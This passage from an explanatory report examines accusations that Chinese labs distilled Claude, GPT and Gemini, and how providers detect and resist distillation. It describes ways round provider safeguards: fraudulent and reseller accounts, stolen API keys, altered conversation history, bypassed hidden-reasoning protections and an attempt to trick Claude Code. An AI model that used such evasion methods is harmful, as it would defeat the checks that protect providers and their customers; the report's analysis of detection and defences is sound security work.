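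Later updates explain part of the mismatch. DeepSeek could have used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Gemini previews for the R1 update of May 2025. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) mentions that some developers claimed the updated R1 had drawn on Gemini. But DeepSeek released no later version of R1, so Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cannot have contributed to any public R1.

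These four could have contributed to V3 only if "V3" includes its successors. GPT-5 came out two weeks before V3.1, which left very little time to collect outputs and train on them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on the same day as V3.2-Exp, so the first model that could plausibly have been trained on its outputs is the V3.2 of December 2025. Every model on the list fits that reading, but the agencies' end date of "mid-2025" is then several months too early, and no other reading of "R1 and V3" makes it correct for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

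The agencies' list of abilities also suggests a later period. It includes "agentic functions", meaning carrying out tasks with tools, but Guo and colleagues write that R1 could not use tools. The agencies' list of models also leaves out o1, the obvious teacher for R1 and the model at the centre of the suspicions in January 2025.

The agencies most likely combined records from different periods and attributed them to DeepSeek's two best-known models. Their accusation could still be largely true of the models DeepSeek built later in 2025. They may also have intelligence they can't publish, but the entry on DeepSeek contains no logs, account details or volumes that would let anyone else check. The entry adds little to what OpenAI had already alleged about the original R1.

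### The $5.6 million figure

The agencies also call DeepSeek's "publicly quoted training costs of $5.6M" misleading, because the figure leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. They raise this while discussing R1, but the figure is for V3. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek counted 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. Nearly all of this was for pre-training. DeepSeek stated that the sum covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people quoted it as the full cost of developing the model.

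Turning V3-Base into R1 took another 147,000 hours, or $294,000 at the same price. R1-Zero accounted for $202,000 of that, the fine-tuning data for $10,000 and the final R1 for $82,000.

As the agencies say, these sums include no payments to American providers, but such payments might not have added much. R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples averaged about 5,400 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of o1's output at the time, so buying that much text from o1 would have cost about $260,000, less than 5% of the V3 figure. The agencies may instead mean what the American companies spent developing the models that produced the text. That amount would be far larger, but it would measure how much DeepSeek saved by distilling, not what it left out of its accounts.

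## Who else has been accused, and on what scale?

US companies and officials have accused at least eight Chinese companies of unauthorised distillation. The largest case by volume involves Alibaba. Almost all the figures come from Anthropic, which has published totals and descriptions of what it saw but not the underlying records. At least one American company has done the same. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models.

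### Anthropic's first three

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Shanghai company MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot, and just over 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek.

MiniMax wanted Claude's skill at writing software and using tools. Moonshot wanted a broader range of abilities, including data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. It later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek sought reasoning and grading, and also asked for inoffensive answers to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted those answers to teach its models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

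Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic also found that the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. The fast switch alone is weak evidence of distillation, because any keen customer might do the same.

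Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three attributions, based on technical traces left by the accounts and, in some cases, on other companies' observations of the same actors. It did not publish the traces or name the companies. None of the three laboratories had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

Sokhansanj suggests that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude may be closer to what every AI company does, but notes that DeepSeek's models are among China's strongest. Those exchanges would fill less than a fifth of a fine-tuning set the size of R1's, while MiniMax's would fill 16 such sets.

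Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all complained of distillation. Google published a report on adversarial distillation early in 2026, and OpenAI said in its February memo to Congress that most of the hostile activity came from China, with occasional traces from Russia, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Toner considers Anthropic's account the most detailed of the three. Because the three companies reported similar behaviour, it is less likely that Anthropic misread its own traffic, although all three have a commercial interest in complaining.

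### Alibaba

Anthropic made its next accusation in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June 2026, which Reuters obtained. Anthropic blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). The operators targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, which The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* calls Claude's most commercially valuable skills. Alibaba had no comment.

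That comes to about 26 exchanges per account per day, a normal amount for a programmer who uses Claude at work. The accusation therefore depends on Anthropic's evidence that the accounts belonged together, and outsiders have not seen that evidence.

Anthropic also had reasons to press the matter. It had filed confidentially that month to go public, and cheap imitations of Claude could take customers from it. In the same letter, it asked for penalties on companies that distil without permission. These interests are a reason to want an independent check of the figures, though they don't make the figures wrong.

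### The September figures

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives much larger numbers, which the table compares with the earlier ones. It covers seven Chinese laboratories, including Zhipu (which calls itself Z.ai abroad), the phone maker Xiaomi and the AI company SenseTime. Anthropic gave no dates for the February counts, and its September report gives no totals for MiniMax or SenseTime.

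| Published | Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude, more than | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | not given | 150,000 | |
| February | Moonshot | not given | 3.4 million | |
| February | MiniMax | not given | 13 million | |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April–5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May–July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| September | Moonshot | May–July | 23 million | 250,000 |
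| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The two Alibaba counts overlap, so they can't be added. If the June count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place after 5 June. Those exchanges would have averaged about 2.2 million a day for eight weeks, compared with a peak of nearly 3 million, and most would have come after Anthropic complained to the Senate. Alternatively, Anthropic may have later found more of the earlier traffic and added it to Alibaba's total.

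The new figure for DeepSeek weakens the argument Sokhansanj made in July using the February count. In two weeks, DeepSeek generated about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to it in February.

These numbers don't measure how much training data each company obtained, because Anthropic counts several different activities as exchanges. It says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. It saved "at least a portion" of the results for training, so some of the traffic may have only answered customers. Most of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June were for cleaning up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its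 training software and study model architectures, which is AI research rather than distillation.

These companies' customers also have a grievance. Anthropic found that the forwarded requests contained passwords and company documents. One included surveillance footage from a user who was probably linked to the Chinese military and thought they were using Kimi. Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations to Claude, including the names and email addresses of people writing in at least a dozen languages. Anthropic thinks Xiaomi may have offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model partly to attract more conversations to replay.

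A laboratory can also get Claude's answers without contacting Anthropic. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from apps and routing services that had logged their users' exchanges. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to collect the conversations.

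Anthropic now says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Its February disclosure did not say where the data ended up. A provider can normally tell from its logs only that somebody collected answers, but several of these laboratories also asked Claude for help with their training software, so Anthropic may have seen part of what they did next. It has published descriptions of these requests, but too few for anyone else to confirm what Alibaba trained.

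### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused the company of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest generally available model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the alleged distillation a "heist". Kratsios had already accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation in April (Axios, 2026, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*), but this time he named one company and one model.

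Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes the reply and outside experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless". The experts objected that officials had not justified the accusation and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Moonshot denied building K3 by distillation and credited its own innovations.

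Xian's dates leave out the few days after 9 June when Fable 5 was available before its suspension. More importantly, a developer doesn't need the teacher's answers until late in training. With 2,000 chips, the computing that turned V3-Base into R1 would take about three days. Moonshot would still have had to collect the answers and test the result, so two weeks was tight but not impossible. The dates do rule out the strongest version of the accusation, that most of K3's abilities came from Fable 5, but Fable 5 could have improved K3 at the end of its training.

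Anthropic's own report offers little support for the claim that Moonshot copied Fable 5. Anthropic writes that the campaigns it attributed to Chinese laboratories targeted Opus-class models, which rank below Fable. In the overview of the report's full edition, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it writes that only one distillation case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. The only attempt on Fable that Anthropic describes was by Zhipu, which wanted the model's hacking skills but gave up and moved to other models with weaker safeguards. This doesn't clear Moonshot, because the report covers selected cases and officials may have information that Anthropic left out. But Anthropic has not publicly described Moonshot copying Fable. The broader charge that Moonshot distilled Claude has more support, since Anthropic counted 23 million exchanges in the three months around K3's release.

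### What the US agencies added

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the claim that Moonshot had taken "significant" data from Fable 5 for K3, and added that Moonshot had used GPT-4o for the earlier Kimi K2. Their advisory also names Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai, StepFun (another Shanghai developer) and DeepSeek, though the DeepSeek entry fits poorly with the models' release dates.

According to the agencies, Alibaba distilled Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to make Qwen better at software engineering, customer service and creating images and characters. They say MiniMax used Claude and Gemini models to improve the reasoning and coding of its M2 model, and tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into operating as a MiniMax product. StepFun allegedly used nine Claude and GPT models between late 2025 and early 2026 to improve the coding and agentic skills of its Step 4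 model. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarises the agencies' claim that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

Some of these entries have problems too. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, a month before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, one of M2's supposed teachers, so that claim can only be true of a later update. The list for Moonshot includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which are two names for the same model. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence. Distilling it requires no fake accounts and isn't obviously wrong. Mistakes like these suggest that nobody checked the lists carefully before publication, though they don't show that the accusations are false.

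The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. They infer this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication, but the only overall figure they give is billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. That much text could fill a fine-tuning set like R1's and matter a great deal late in training, but the volume can't show how much a model gained from it.

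It is also unclear how independent the advisory is of the companies' complaints. Caixin Global reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed hard for the investigation. The agencies don't separate what the companies told them from what they found themselves, and they publish no logs or account records. They are more cautious about Beijing's role, writing only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that Beijing ordered them.

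The agencies advise American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share intelligence and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that a customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed it as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

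### American companies do it too

The clearest admission by any large developer came from xAI, an American company. On 30 April 2026, Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had helped to found. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, and Musk answered that AI companies generally do this. When the lawyer took that as a yes, Musk replied "Partly", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models*. Semafor described this as perhaps the biggest revelation of the trial up to then.

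Musk's statement is better evidence than a rival's accusation because he made it in open court and against his own company's interest. But he didn't say which models xAI used, when, or how many answers it collected, and "partly" could mean anything from a small experiment to a major source of training data. His statement also doesn't show that xAI used fake accounts, as Anthropic alleges the Chinese companies did. The agencies list xAI's own Grok models among those that Chinese companies distilled.

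China's commerce ministry replied to the claims about K3 on 27 July with a wider counter-accusation. It said that "many U.S. AI companies" have distilled Chinese models for their own research and training, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The ministry called the American accusations baseless and a double standard, and it too pointed to the short interval between the American and Chinese releases. It named no American company and published no evidence.

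The ministry may well be right about the facts, because Chinese developers publish many strong open-weight models. But the licences for models such as R1 and Kimi K2 allow American companies to distil them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid the conduct they complain of. Musk's testimony is a much better example of a double standard than anything in the ministry's statement.

Some large American companies also worry about where the accusations may lead. On 24 July, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, published a letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face. According to Caixin Global, the signatories defended distillation as an essential technique and asked policymakers not to confuse it with unauthorised data collection. They did not dispute in the letter that such collection takes place. On 10 August, Meta released the weights of its Muse Glimmer model and openly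 described using distillation throughout training.

### Chinese military researchers

The evidence that outsiders can check most easily concerns much smaller projects. The researchers describe what they did in their own publications, so checking it doesn't depend on an American company's logs. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents linked to the military or security institutions. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, had analysed over 60 of them, and Reuters verified the literature and found about two dozen more cases.

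One paper came from Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Its researchers wanted a model that could work with sensitive military source code, which they could not entrust to an outside service. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a model that classifies social media posts for monitoring and moderation.

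Cheung sees the papers as evidence of a systematic effort to capture the reasoning of Western models for surveillance, cyber warfare and tactical decisions. The examples that Reuters describes are more modest. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were old, cheap models by 2026, and the models distilled from them were specialised tools, not rivals to GPT or Claude. Two other examples involve shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone and running a target-recognition model on hardware in the field. Reuters names no American teacher model for either, and both could be ordinary uses of distillation to make a model smaller. The total of 80 therefore shows how common the technique is in Chinese military research, but not how often an American model was the teacher.

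The army, China's foreign ministry and OpenAI did not respond to Reuters. Anthropic replied that it does not offer Claude commercially in China and monitors for violations. Chinese military researchers have also begun to treat distillation as a threat to their own models. In January 2026, a team at the Army Engineering University published a paper on how an outsider could reverse-engineer a model without access to its weights, and proposed ways to hide the information its answers reveal.

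## Can a provider spot and stop distillation while it happens?

Providers catch distillation campaigns, but often only after the distillers have collected many answers. Stopping a campaign is harder because a reseller can quickly replace a banned account, and most ways of making answers less useful for training also make them less useful to honest customers.

### What gives a campaign away

A single request rarely looks suspicious. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with "complete and transparent reasoning". A consultant might write that prompt for ordinary work, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

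A provider therefore has to compare requests, starting with their text. Ordinary customers' prompts vary with their work, whereas a distiller tends to reuse the same structures and concentrate on the few skills most valuable for training. Anthropic has built classifiers, programs that sort requests into categories, to detect these patterns and attempts to draw out Claude's reasoning.

Account activity can be better evidence of distillation than the prompts, because many people might write similar prompts by chance, but unrelated customers rarely share a payment method and send requests at the same times. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts behaved identically, shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. It inferred that DeepSeek was spreading requests across the accounts to get more answers and avoid detection.

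Linking accounts shows that one operator runs them, but it doesn't identify the operator. To do that, Anthropic relied mainly on metadata, the information that accompanies a request, and on the requests' network addresses. Anthropic says the metadata led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. If that is right, the metadata is much better evidence of who was responsible than any pattern in the prompts.

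The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest some simpler warning signs in their September 2026 advisory, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance or a single customer that sends as much traffic as a large company. They also recommend comparing what a subscriber pays with how much they use, because Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. All these signs can have innocent explanations, such as a start-up launching a popular product.

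A provider can't be sure from the content of the requests either. The Frontier Model Forum notes that people also use each of the common distillation methods for harmless purposes. A company may ask a strong model to grade another model's answers to find out how good they are, and a student may ask for every step of a proof to learn it.

### Why a single account can look ordinary

Distillers often buy access from proxy resellers, which the US agencies call "transfer stations", instead of opening all the accounts themselves. According to Anthropic, these businesses create thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen credit cards. They also use stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's software, so some of the traffic appears to come from a real company that knows nothing about it.

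Anthropic reports that one reseller's network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Such networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms that also sell Claude. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. The US agencies add that some distillers automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks them.

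This mixing makes an account's behaviour hard to interpret. In a separate investigation of risky biological research, Anthropic found a reseller using one account to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Traffic like that could also come from a busy office. Some of a reseller's customers may also have no interest in training a model and use the reseller because Claude isn't sold where they live.

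A distillation campaign can use so many accounts that each one does little. Anthropic's first three cases involved about 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts, an average of about 667 per account. Anthropic didn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but that average would be about 22 exchanges a day over 30 days, or 7 a day over 90. Both rates are lower than the later Alibaba campaign's 26 a day, which is a normal amount for a programmer.

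Some accounts are busier than average. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, which means an average of at least 3,400 each. Over 90 days, that could be as few as 38 a day. A daily limit low enough to stop these accounts would also stop many honest programmers.

### Most flagged accounts may be innocent

Distillers are a small minority of customers, so even a detector that rarely makes mistakes may flag more honest customers than distillers.

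Here is an invented example. Suppose a provider has 5 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers. Its detector catches 95% of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. It therefore flags 22,800 guilty accounts and 49,760 innocent ones, and the share of flagged accounts that are guilty is:

$$\frac{0.95 \times 24{,}000}{0.95 \times 24{,}000 + 0.01 \times 4{,}976{,}000} = \frac{22{,}800}{72{,}560} \approx 31\%$$

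If the provider banned every flagged account, more than two-thirds of the bans would fall on honest customers. For 90% of the flagged accounts to be distilling, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 2,000 honest customers.

A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. Suppose the provider also looks for shared payment details among the accounts already flagged, and this check catches 80% of the distillers' accounts but only 2% of the honest customers'. That leaves 18,240 distillers' accounts and about 995 honest customers', so about 95% of the remaining accounts belong to distillers. But nearly a quarter of the original 24,000 distillers' accounts now escape.

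Shared payment cards and synchronised timing help providers link accounts, so resellers try to vary anything that could reveal a connection. Anthropic says Moonshot used varied account types, which made it harder to recognise the accounts as one operation.

Detecting distillation in time to stop it is also difficult. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a provider is more likely to recognise distillation from a batch of related requests than from a single one. But they think existing systems for doing this mostly work in hindsight, because a provider first has to discover which requests belong together. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running, but didn't say how many of the 13 million exchanges had already taken place.

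Some ways of collecting data leave the provider almost nothing to detect. When a laboratory buys saved transcripts, as SenseTime did, the provider sees only real people using the model for ordinary purposes.

### Checking customers and restricting access

A provider can make it harder to open an account. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says fraudsters exploited most often. This should raise resellers' costs, but it does little about stolen API keys, because those keys belong to real companies that have already passed the checks.

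A provider can also take the more drastic step of selling a model only to selected customers. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Claude Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. All the attacks it found from seven Chinese laboratories were on models that anyone in a supported country could use. This is the best result Anthropic reports for any of its defences, but the company could hardly restrict every model this way, since it makes its money by selling access.

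A provider can also keep a model generally available but refuse requests on a sensitive subject. Claude Fable 5 refuses to help with hacking, which seems to have stopped Zhipu from copying that skill. Javaheri and colleagues consider such refusals a sensible trade-off within a narrow field. They wouldn't work for general programming, because many customers pay for the same help that distillers want.

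### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also give users only a summary of a model's reasoning, so even honest users can't fully check how the model reached its answer.

Anthropic still has to let Claude use its earlier reasoning as a conversation continues. When a developer's software sends a new message through the API, it also sends back the earlier conversation. This includes Claude's reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which the developer can store and return but not read.

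Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* sets out stricter rules for these blocks. The API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it, and returns an error if anything has changed. Anthropic introduced the check because changing the earlier conversation is a common technique in large-scale distillation.

A second rule lets only the account that created a block, or a linked account, use it. It makes it harder for a distiller to move saved conversations to a new account after a ban, and it also protects private information if someone leaks a transcript. The two rules cover different sets of models:

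| Model | Conversation must be unchanged | Blocks tied to one account or linked accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | All API accounts | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | All API accounts | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | API accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Not listed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | API accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Not listed |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | API accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
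| Claude Haiku 5.5 | API accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Yes |

Anthropic began with new accounts because it saw the most distillation among them. The rules also apply to customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, so a distiller can't avoid them by switching platforms.

The restrictions also affect honest developers. Many programs shorten old messages in long conversations, insert reminders, or change the available tools halfway through a task, and the API may now reject their requests. Anthropic offers alternatives for the common cases. Developers can also have the affected blocks removed, but Claude then continues without its earlier reasoning and may produce significantly more text, which costs more. People who use Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything.

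Distillers and researchers have already bypassed some of the protections companies place on hidden reasoning, so the new rules may block one method of extraction without making it impossible.

### Giving suspects worse training material

A provider can keep answering a suspected distiller instead of banning it, but make the answers worse to train on, as the NSA, CISA and FBI advise. The changes have to be subtle because, according to the agencies, Chinese companies test the quality of their data to detect such defences.

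*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) introduced a well-known method for disrupting distillation. A language model often has several reasonable choices for its next token. The method makes the provider's model favour the choices that would do the most damage to a student model trained on them.

The provider doesn't know which student the distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy. It measures the proxy's loss $\ell$ on a task it wants to protect, such as mathematics, and calculates the gradient $g$, the direction in which a small change to the proxy's weights $\theta_P$ would increase that loss fastest. It then makes a copy of the proxy and moves the copy's weights a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in that direction, which makes the copy slightly worse at mathematics.

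For each token $x$ that the teacher might write next, the provider compares the probabilities the two versions assign to it:

$$\hat{\Delta}(x) = \frac{\log p(x;\theta_P+\epsilon g)-\log p(x;\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

A positive score means the worse version is more likely to write this token. Training on the token would therefore tend to make the proxy worse at mathematics, and the provider hopes the same is true of the distiller's student. Testing this directly would require trying a training step on every token in the vocabulary and measuring the loss each time, which would be far too slow. Savani and colleagues avoid this with a mathematical symmetry. For small steps, the effect of training on a token is proportional to the product of two gradients, and that product also gives the change in the token's probability when the weights move along $g$. Running the proxy twice is therefore enough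 to score every token.

The teacher then chooses its next token with adjusted probabilities:

$$p'(x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log p_T(x)}{\tau}+\lambda\hat{\Delta}(x)\right)$$

Here $p_T$ is the teacher's normal probability, $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.5, "then" 0.3 and "hence" 0.2. If the adjustments $\lambda\hat{\Delta}$ are 0, +0.5 and −0.5, the probabilities become about 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11. Doubling $\lambda$ changes them to 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. All three words make sense here, but a strong enough adjustment can also make unsuitable words likely.

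Savani and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the teacher, a Llama model as the student and a Qwen model as the proxy. The student ended up less accurate than it had been before distillation, while the teacher still got 70% of its answers right. Raising the temperature until the student's accuracy fell as much reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20%. The result shows that the proxy doesn't have to come from the same model family as the student.

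Still, 70% is a poor result for a paying customer. Without any defence, the same teacher scored about 89% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026). The two tests may not be exactly comparable.

The altered text can also look strange. Savani and colleagues publish an example from a setting with about 71% accuracy, in which the teacher began its answer to a problem about selling paintings by repeating the word "fiber", said it couldn't help with sales calculations, and then gave the right answer, $1,200. At 28% accuracy, another solution turned into nonsense in a mixture of English and Chinese. Customers would notice this, as would a distiller who checked the data.

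Newer methods are designed to hide the damage better. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) targets a few influential parts of the reasoning and leaves the rest coherent. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) also aims for fluent text. It notes that antidistillation sampling requires extra computation because the proxy has to run while the teacher generates text.

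Ma and colleagues take a simpler approach. A second language model rewrites the teacher's reasoning before the user sees it, keeping the answer correct but making the text worse to learn from. Another model proposes instructions for the rewriter. The researchers then train small students on the rewritten text and keep the instructions that harm the students most. Their best version reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, to below 20% on two sets of mathematics problems. Rewording the text before training on it didn't help the students, and the method harmed stronger students more.

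The teacher's accuracy improved by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on the harder MATH set because the rewriter corrected the teacher's mistakes. The rewriter, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, is far larger than the 7-billion-parameter teacher. A company protecting its strongest model has no stronger one to correct it, so it shouldn't expect the same improvement. It would also have to pay for a second model to process every answer.

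The damage may also be short-lived. Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three harmed the student at first. After further training, the students from the two milder settings performed almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm, but it also made the teacher nearly useless to everyone. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial service.

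Javaheri and colleagues used very small models and tested only mathematics, so their result may not hold for the largest models. But it is also a reason to be cautious about Ma and colleagues' figures, because they measured their students only after ordinary fine-tuning and left other kinds of distillation to future work.

These methods also have less text to alter in practice than in the experiments, which altered full reasoning traces. The big closed providers already hide those traces, so they mostly have only the answer left to alter. A provider can't do much to spoil a computer program or a proof as training data without making it worse for the person who asked for it.

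If a provider alters answers only for suspected distillers, most customers are protected, but honest customers flagged by mistake get worse answers without knowing it. In the invented example above, there would be 49,760 of them. If the defence reduced accuracy by 10%, a customer who used to get 90 right answers out of 100 would get 81.

### Sharing evidence with competitors

When a distiller uses several providers, each one sees only part of the campaign. Suppose a reseller uses the same stolen card to pay for an account at each of three companies. Each company sees one ordinary customer, and they can find the connection only by comparing records. The US agencies therefore want model developers, cloud platforms and the services that route requests between them to share what they find.

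Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum. But Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that they shared little about distillation because they weren't sure what antitrust law allowed.

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that harm competition. Sharing the details of a stolen card seems harmless, but an agreement to identify suspected distillers and cut them off could look like established companies joining forces against cheaper competitors, because the suspects are often rivals too. This concern hardly arises with ordinary criminals. For example, when Anthropic found a dating-app fraud that used several companies' models, it shared its findings with the other laboratories.

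According to Just Security, narrow sharing of security information would probably be lawful under the "rule of reason", by which courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But each case requires its own analysis, and cautious company lawyers are likely to slow the sharing down. Account networks and techniques change quickly, so information that arrives after a long legal review may be of little use.

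The US government has cleared up similar antitrust uncertainty before. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law, which they enforce, shouldn't prevent companies from legitimately sharing cybersecurity information. Congress wrote a broader version of that protection into law the following year. The Law Reform Institute, a group to which the Just Security article's author belongs, has asked the two agencies for a similar statement on distillation and wants Congress to follow it with a legal safe harbour. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI can't replace either, because those agencies don't set antitrust policy.

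## Can a finished model be shown to have learned from another?

A developer that trains on a teacher model's transcripts from a data vendor may never appear in the teacher's logs, but the teacher's owner can still examine the finished student model. In experiments, the best tests can show that a student trained on a particular teacher's text. They can't show how the developer got that text, and several work only if the student's weights are public.

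### A model that gives the wrong name

A chatbot sometimes identifies itself as ChatGPT or Claude when another company built it. A language model has no special information about its maker, so it produces whatever name its training makes likely. If its training data included thousands of Claude's conversations, some of which contained Claude's name, the model may give that name as its own.

In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of the 41 models named the wrong developer when asked who made them. Five named OpenAI, four Anthropic and four DeepSeek, and some named more than one depending on the question. The 11 include models from the French company Mistral and the American non-profit AllenAI, so the mistake isn't limited to models from Chinese developers.

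In *STEMMA* (2026), too, most of the wrong answers named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. But this could be because people constantly write about these companies and post their chatbots' answers online. A model may also send users to another company's documentation, a related mistake that *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) attributes to the many references to popular services in general training data. A wrong name is therefore little more than a reason to look further. A correct name doesn't rule out learning from another model either, because a developer can teach a model its name with a few examples.

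### Similar wording

A tester could instead compare the student's answers with those of several possible teachers and pick the closest match. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this on 19 small students that they had trained themselves, so they knew each student's teacher. Each student had one of three teachers, and a fourth model served as a decoy, so guessing would find the teacher 25% of the time.

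| True teacher | Shared word sequences | How likely the student finds the text | The same, compared with the model before distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The second test measures the probability the student gives to each candidate's text. It fails because some text is easy for any model to predict. The third test corrects for this by using an earlier version of the student as a reference:

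$$f = \ell_R - \ell_S$$

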